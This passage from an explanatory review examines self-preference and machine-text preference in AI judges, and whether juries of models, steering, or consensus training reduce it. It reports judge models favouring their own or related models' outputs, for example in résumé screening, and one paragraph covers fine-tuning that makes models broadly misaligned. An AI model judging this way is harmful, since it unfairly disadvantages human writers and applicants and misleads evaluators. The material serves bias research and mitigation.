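*Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that a judge can acquire a preference through training. Developers often train a small, cheap judge on the verdicts and explanations of a larger model, called the teacher. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B this way and tested it on pairs of answers in which GPT-4 had written the worse one after being told to go off topic, leave things out or include errors.

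| Training of the judge | Correct on pairs where GPT-4's answer is worse | Agreement with people on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5's verdicts | 27% | 70% |
| GPT-4's verdicts | 18% | 70% |
| GPT-4's verdicts, corrected | 39% | 72% |

Training on GPT-4's verdicts made Mistral a better judge on the general test but a much worse one when GPT-4 had written the bad answer. A developer who checked only the general test would have missed the problem. GPT-4's bad answers were designed to mislead, which probably explains why Mistral did worse than guessing on them even before the training.

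Mistral didn't write GPT-4's answers, so recognizing its own text can't explain why it favored them. It seems to have learned the preference partly from GPT-4's explanations. When Liu and colleagues kept only the training examples on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had reached the same verdict, the judge trained on GPT-4's explanations was still less accurate on these pairs than the one trained on GPT-3.5's (18% compared with 23%). One of GPT-4's explanations in the training data stressed depth and extensive citations, which are common in its own answers.

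The correction in the table's last row removes doubtful verdicts from the training data and has another model rewrite the explanations to focus on serious flaws. Filtering the verdicts alone gave 27% accuracy, rewriting the explanations alone gave 34%, and doing both gave 39%.

A judge can also favor other models because of how they were trained. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that in most of the model pairs tested, judges strongly preferred answers from models trained on data the judge had generated. To avoid own-model preference, a developer therefore needs to know which models generated training data for the judge and for the models it compares.

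### What would happen with human-written text?

No study appears to have suppressed a judge's recognition of its own text and then tested whether it still favored machine writing over human writing. Panickssery and colleagues included human summaries, but their training was meant to increase self-recognition. *Breaking the Mirror* steered a judge away from its own summaries, but all the candidate summaries were machine-written.

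A model that stopped recognizing its own text would presumably still share other models' preference for machine-written text. With product descriptions, that would leave nearly all of the favoritism in place, because Żatuchin found no detectable extra preference there for a model's own text over other models' text.

Steering could unintentionally affect more than self-recognition. After Ackerman and Panickssery cut all texts to the same length, Llama 3 8B could still tell its own writing from people's, but could hardly tell it from other models'. They also built their steering vector by contrasting the model's text with human text. The texts that most strongly activated the vector were cheerful and conversational, and those at the other end were unpleasant or technical.

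The direction may therefore represent "this sounds like an AI assistant" as much as "I wrote this". If so, steering against it could reduce the judge's preference for machine-written text in general, along with its preference for its own text. It might also make the judge undervalue friendly, clear writing by people.

Researchers could test this on Laurito and colleagues' product descriptions by removing the vector while Llama reads the candidates and recording how often it chooses its own descriptions, other models' and the sellers'. Removing a random vector would serve as a control. If Llama chose its own descriptions less often but not other models', the vector would be specific to its own text. If it chose all machine-written descriptions less often, the vector would represent a style that models share.

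### Side effects

Fine-tuning can damage a model in obvious ways. After some of the training runs by Panickssery and colleagues, the models wrote summaries containing only the characters "1" and "2".

Less visible changes are also possible. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that start behaving badly in general after training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice. In some experiments, they also trained the models on 2,000 pairs of summaries, with random answers about which one the model had written, to try to reduce recognition to chance.

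Adding this training before or after the harmful training made Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B more misaligned than the harmful training alone did. OpenAI's safety checks rejected the GPT-4.1 versions, so the researchers couldn't measure them.

Training with correct authorship answers, or recognition training, had the opposite effect. One kind of harmful training raised GPT-4.1's average misalignment score from 0.03 to 0.49. Recognition training afterward reversed most of this increase, about as well as training on general knowledge or correct advice did. When done before the harmful training, recognition training was the only one of the four methods tested that improved all four measures of misalignment in GPT-4.1.

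These results don't show that lowering recognition would harm an ordinary judge. The models trained on random answers had also received harmful training, and training on random answers to some other question might have made them worse too. But if the results hold up, developers may face a conflict, because the recognition training that protected models here is similar to the training that made two of St. Amand and colleagues' three judges rank their own answers higher.

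## Does a jury of different models help?

A jury combines the verdicts of several judges, in the hope that their biases differ enough to cancel out. Unlike training and steering, it doesn't change the judges themselves.

### What averaging removes

Suppose K judges score a text that one of them wrote. Every judge adds a shared preference s for machine-written text, and the author adds an own-model bonus b on top of that. The jury's average bias toward the text is

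average bias = [(K − 1) × s + (s + b)] / K = s + b/K

Suppose every judge favors machine-written text by 40 points and its own text by 2 more, which are close to the sizes in Żatuchin's re-analysis of product descriptions. A model judging alone then favors its own text by 42 points. A jury of that model and four others favors the text by 40.4 points, and the four others without it favor the text by 40. Adding more judges wouldn't help, because they would share the 40-point preference.

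If the sizes were reversed, with an own-model bonus of 40 and a shared preference of 2, the jury of five would cut the bias from 42 points to 10, and leaving out the model that wrote the text would cut it to 2. A jury therefore greatly reduces own-model preference but does almost nothing about a preference that all its members hold.

Voting can even make a shared preference worse. Suppose each of five judges picks the machine's description in 78% of pairs, independently of the others. The machine's description then wins the majority vote in about 93% of pairs. Voting strengthens whatever most of the judges lean toward, which is also why a jury of independent, mostly accurate judges is more accurate than its members.

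Leaving out the author can also bias the scores when judges grade texts one at a time. If Ash is a harsh grader, its grades lower every model's score except its own, which gives Ash an advantage. An evaluator can avoid this by first subtracting each judge's average grade from that judge's grades, or by having judges compare texts in pairs and leaving out the two models that wrote them.

Some methods define bias in a way that excludes preferences all the judges share. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reduces the number of judgments a jury needs by rotating through the judges, so that only one scores each item. It measures a judge's bias as a departure from the whole panel's mean score, so a preference that the whole panel holds doesn't count as bias. Gold panels have the same weakness when used as a reference standard.

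### Why whole families should be left out

Leaving out only the author isn't enough if one of its relatives stays on the jury. In the kettle example, Cedar exceeded the human figure by 15 points, Birch by 20 and Ash by 28. A jury of these three and two more models like Cedar would exceed it by 18.6 points on average. Removing Ash, the author, would lower the excess to 16.25 points, and removing its relative Birch as well would lower it to Cedar's 15.

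Awuni and colleagues measured how much judges favor their relatives in four families of openly available models from 2024. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families to 194 requests, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own text. The table shows how often each family's answers won, counting a verdict that changed with the order as half a win:

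| Family that wrote the answer | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges | Lift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

(The last row's lift differs slightly from the subtraction because of rounding.) If the researchers had not held the writer's family fixed, they would have found a bias of 16 points for Qwen, the best writer, and almost none for Yi, the worst.

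Better writing doesn't explain the same-family effect. On 248 pairs where two human annotators agreed, adding their verdict to the statistical model left the effect almost unchanged.

Predictability may explain much of a judge's preference for answers from its own model family. Awuni and colleagues measured the probabilities that each judge gave to the first 400 characters of every answer. The typical perplexity was about 2 for answers from the judge's own family and about 4 for the rest. Before they accounted for this difference, sharing a family with the judge raised an answer's odds of winning by about 35%, compared with about 12% afterwards. The log-odds coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

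They don't treat the 61% as the share caused by predictability, because something else could make an answer both more predictable to a judge and more appealing to it. An evaluator can use a jury without settling that question, since leaving out the family removes the lift whatever its cause.

The judges also changed 55.4% of their verdicts when the order of the texts in a pair was reversed. Those pairs can't contribute to the lift, which probably makes it look smaller. The lift was 21.1 points on the pairs where the verdict stayed the same, but this isn't a corrected estimate, because some judges supplied far more of those pairs than others.

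The choice of jurors can change who wins. The researchers compared a balanced jury, with one judge from each model family, to juries in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates, and the outcome differed on 18.5% of pairs. Family preference can't explain all of these differences, because any change in membership alters some verdicts. Removing one family from the balanced jury changed 2.2% to 13.4% of outcomes.

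Instead of leaving out model families related to the candidates, a jury can include one relative of each candidate. The two bonuses then cancel if they are equal. Gemma's bonus was more than twice Llama's, so leaving out both families is safer.

The developer's name is an imperfect guide to which models are related. *Preference Leakage* took small "student" models trained on a larger model's answers and compared their win rates under two judges, one related to the larger model and one unrelated. Its score is how far the related judge's win rate exceeds the average of the two win rates, as a percentage of that average. If the related judge gives a student a win rate of 60% and the unrelated judge gives it 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

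The average score was 23.6% when the judge itself had written the student's training data, and 19.3% when either the judge or the model that wrote the data had learned from the other. It was only 8.9% when the two models came from the same series, and 2.8% when they came from different series by the same developer. Training history therefore matters more than the brand, but most developers don't disclose it. The scores also varied by model, and were close to zero when GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B were the two judges.

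### The first jury

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, proposed replacing one large judge with several small ones from different families. Their jury consisted of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. In one test, the judges saw a factual question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and voted on whether the model was right. The table shows agreement with human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

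| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best single member of the jury | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Jury of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The jury beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost seven to eight times less. Part of the gap in scores came from GPT-4's prompt, since telling it not to "overthink" raised its score on Natural Questions to 0.725. The jury scored barely higher than its own best member on two sets and slightly lower on the third.

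Verga and colleagues also compared the accuracy scores each judge gave various models with the scores people gave them. The differences had a standard deviation of 2.2 points for the jury and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the highest of any judge. On one set of questions, each model in the jury inflated its own score more than any other judge did. Models stayed on the jury when their own answers were scored, so the jury diluted this inflation but didn't remove it.

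That is good evidence that a jury reduces own-model preference. It doesn't show whether a jury reduces the preference for machine-written text that models share, because models wrote all the answers and style should have little effect when a judge has a reference answer to compare them with.

### How many votes is a jury worth?

Juries improve accuracy when their members make different mistakes. Suppose each judge's error has variance v, and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The average of K judges then has an error variance of

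v × [1 + (K − 1) × r] / K

The average of n independent judges would have a variance of v/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the jury is worth:

effective votes = K / [1 + (K − 1) × r]

The jury has K effective votes when r = 0 and only one when r = 1. As K grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and a judge was counted as wrong if its answer differed from their most common one.

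Kohli recorded a 1 for each error and a 0 for each correct answer, then calculated the correlation between the records of every two judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent judges would have all been wrong on less than one.

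Adding judges therefore brought little. The jury's majority vote never clearly beat the best single judge:

| Task | Jury of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better chatbot answer (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy on the first task. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or by estimates of its typical mistakes, closed at most 11% of such gaps between actual juries and independent ones.

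The jury still has one advantage. An evaluator needs an answer key to find the best single judge, and without a key, a jury protects against choosing a bad judge. But a jury can also hide a bad judge. *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of psychological safety in chatbots, argues that if one judge misses dangerous replies, averaging only mixes its leniency into the jury's score.

Choosing judges from different companies didn't make them independent. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The jury was worth fewer votes when it included only the best judge from each family (1.93) or when the judges were asked to reason step by step (1.94).

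Polling one model repeatedly helps even less than polling different models. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that the small model Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with the majority of five. Its errors had a correlation of about 0.95 between votes, which makes five votes equivalent to 1.04 independent votes.

Kohli's tasks didn't compare human text with machine text, so they don't measure favoritism. The results do undermine the assumption that models from different companies make different mistakes. If judges share a preference, adding more of them helps little even when their other errors are independent, because extra votes reduce only the scatter around the shared error. Suppose judges overrate machine text by 40 points on average, and individual verdicts vary around that with a standard deviation of 10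 points. The root mean square error is √(40² + 10²), or 41.2 points, for one judge, 40.6 for a jury equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and 40.1 for nine independent judges.

### Which biases fall by a third?

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) report a more encouraging result in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and a similar number for toxicity. Averaging the ratings of three different models cut the mean size of their bias by 37.0% for sentiment and 34.6% for toxicity.

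Bias here means leniency, measured as how far a judge's average rating lies above or below the average human rating. Pairwise comparison mostly cancels it. Grok 4.1 wrote all the sentences, so the judges had no human text to disfavor. The biases were also small to begin with, at 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity on a seven-point scale.

Some of the improvement came from mixing prompts and rating scales as well as models. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff kept the prompts and scales the same, the reductions were 27.9% and 18.6%. Averaging three independent, normally distributed biases centered on zero would give a reduction of about 42% (1 − 1/√3). The shortfall, especially for toxicity, suggests that the models partly erred in the same direction.

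A jury works best when its members err in opposite directions. *BayesJudge* (2026) simulated judges that helped estimate how human raters make mistakes. Two weak judges, one favoring the first position and the other the last, gave an error of 0.082. Replacing one with a stronger judge that had no position bias raised the error to 0.110 or 0.130, depending on which was replaced. To cancel a preference for machine writing in the same way, a jury would need members that favor human writing. In the product experiment, all five models favored machine-written text.

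### What voting did for résumés

Xu and colleagues applied a jury to human and machine text. They took 2,245 résumés written before AI writing tools became widespread and had models write a new opening summary for each one, based on the rest of the résumé. Each model then chose between its own summary and the applicant's, without being told which was which.

Bias here is the share of choices for the model's own summary minus the share for the human one, after adjusting for length, tone and other features of the text. It ranged from 67 to 82 points in the five larger models, all from 2023 and 2024. At 82 points, a model picks its own summary 91% of the time. In simulated hiring, applicants who used the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own summaries.

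The researchers tried two remedies on three of the models. One was an instruction not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the text. The other was a majority vote among the model and two much smaller ones, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, which they picked because these showed little self-preference. The last row is a calculation of what two coin flips would have done in place of the small models:

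| Remedy | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 79 | 72 |
| Instruction | 61 | 30 | 60 |
| Vote with two small models | 30 | 23 | 29 |
| Vote with two coin flips | 41 | 39.5 | 36 |

Voting looks like the better remedy, but most of its effect needs no judgment from the small models. When they agree with each other, they outvote the large model, and when they disagree, it decides. If they favor neither kind of text, then

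jury's bias = (1 − how often the small models agree) × large model's bias

If two small models on the jury chose at random, they would agree half the time, which would halve the bias. Small models that agreed 60% to 71% of the time would produce the published figures exactly, and they could easily agree that often if both favored whichever summary came first. Xu and colleagues report the drop in bias but not whether the jury's choices matched people's better than before. The drop alone doesn't show that the choices improved, since choosing applicants by lottery would also eliminate the bias.

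Both remedies were meant to weaken self-recognition, but the success of voting isn't evidence that recognition caused the preference. Two indifferent jurors would dilute the preference equally well whether it came from recognition, predictability or style.

The models' choices between two machine-written summaries are more informative, because a judge that rewards its own authorship should also favor its own summaries over another model's. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, and Llama 3.3 70B showed little preference for its own once the researchers adjusted for the text's features. DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries over other models' by 12 to 15.5 points, compared with 72 points over people's. The models therefore probably share most of the preference for machine-written résumés, unless they mistake one another's writing for their own.

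The instruction cut Llama's bias by 49 points without changing either summary, which is hard to explain if predictability alone drove Llama's choices. The instruction also told the judge to focus on the quality of the content, so Llama may have given less weight to style, or it may have started to penalize text that sounded machine-written. With the same instruction, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept most of their bias.

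A jury of GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 would be a better test. If GPT-4o favored its own summaries only because it recognized them, that would not bias the other two models, and the bias should fall by about half. If all three shared a preference and each independently picked GPT-4o's summary over the applicant's 91% of the time, the majority would pick it about 98% of the time. An employer who replaced one large model with three could then make its screening more biased.

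### Training judges on a group's consensus

Running several judges takes more compute than running one, so a developer might prefer to train a single model to reflect the group's view. *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Genii. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B each write several answers to a question. An embedding model then measures how similar each answer is to the other models' answers. All three models then undergo preference training, with the most similar answers as good examples and the least similar as bad ones.

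The models never vote on quality, so the "poll" rewards whatever is typical of the group. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B chose its own wrong answer over a correct rival on three sets of factual questions:

| Training | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 62.9% | 70.1% |
| Consensus of three families | 52.1% | 50.4% | 49.2% |
| Same answers, but good and bad ones picked at random | 53.8% | 50.9% | 57.3% |
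| Consensus of three Qwen2.5 models | 29.6% | 34.7% | 40.8% |

Consensus training helped, but picking the good and bad answers at random worked nearly as well on two of the three sets. For Gemma, random picks made the bias worse, so the consensus did matter. More surprisingly, three models from one family reduced Qwen's harmful choices much more than models from three families did (last row). Genii's effect doesn't seem to depend on combining different families.

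The test also used wrong answers that each model wrote before training. Liu and colleagues found that the trained models had higher perplexity on these old answers. A trained judge may therefore reject them because it no longer writes that way, and may favor its new answers as much as it once favored the old ones. Testing each judge on answers it wrote after training would show whether it does.

Genii could even strengthen the three models' shared preference, because it pulls them all toward one style. Training on the same conversations might also strengthen it. The harmful rates can't measure this effect, since models wrote all the answers.

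### Juries that include people

People are the obvious source of jurors who don't share the models' taste. If h of the K jurors are people without the shared preference, averaging leaves

shared preference × (K − h) / K

If a jury of five averages its members' judgments, replacing one model with a person who doesn't share the models' preference would cut that preference from 40 points to 32, and replacing two would cut it to 24. With a majority vote, a single person has much less influence, because their vote matters only when the four models split evenly. If each model independently picks the machine's text 78% of the time, an even split happens in about 18% of pairs, and less often if the models tend to agree.

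People's mistakes may also overlap less than models' do. Kohli estimates that on the three sentence tasks, ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, and the nine models 2.2 to 2.5. The comparison is biased in people's favor, because the right answer was defined as the one most of them gave, and because the estimate treats their labels on each item as independent draws. Kohli leaves open whether mixed juries would work better.

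Adding a person to the jury could make individual verdicts noisier even while it reduces the average bias. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that people gave inconsistent verdicts on 33% of pairs in complex tasks when the order within the pair changed. The best models tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so on nearly a quarter of difficult pairs.

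Human verdicts may be more useful for measuring the jury's bias than as votes, because noise averages out over many pairs but a preference shared by the models doesn't. Suppose people judge a random sample of 400 product pairs without seeing labels and choose the machine's description in 36% of them, while a jury of models chooses it in 78%. The jury's rate is then about 42 points above the human rate, give or take 6, and the evaluator can correct for that difference across thousands of pairs no person has read. If the same 400 verdicts were used only as votes, they could change the outcome of at most 400 pairs.
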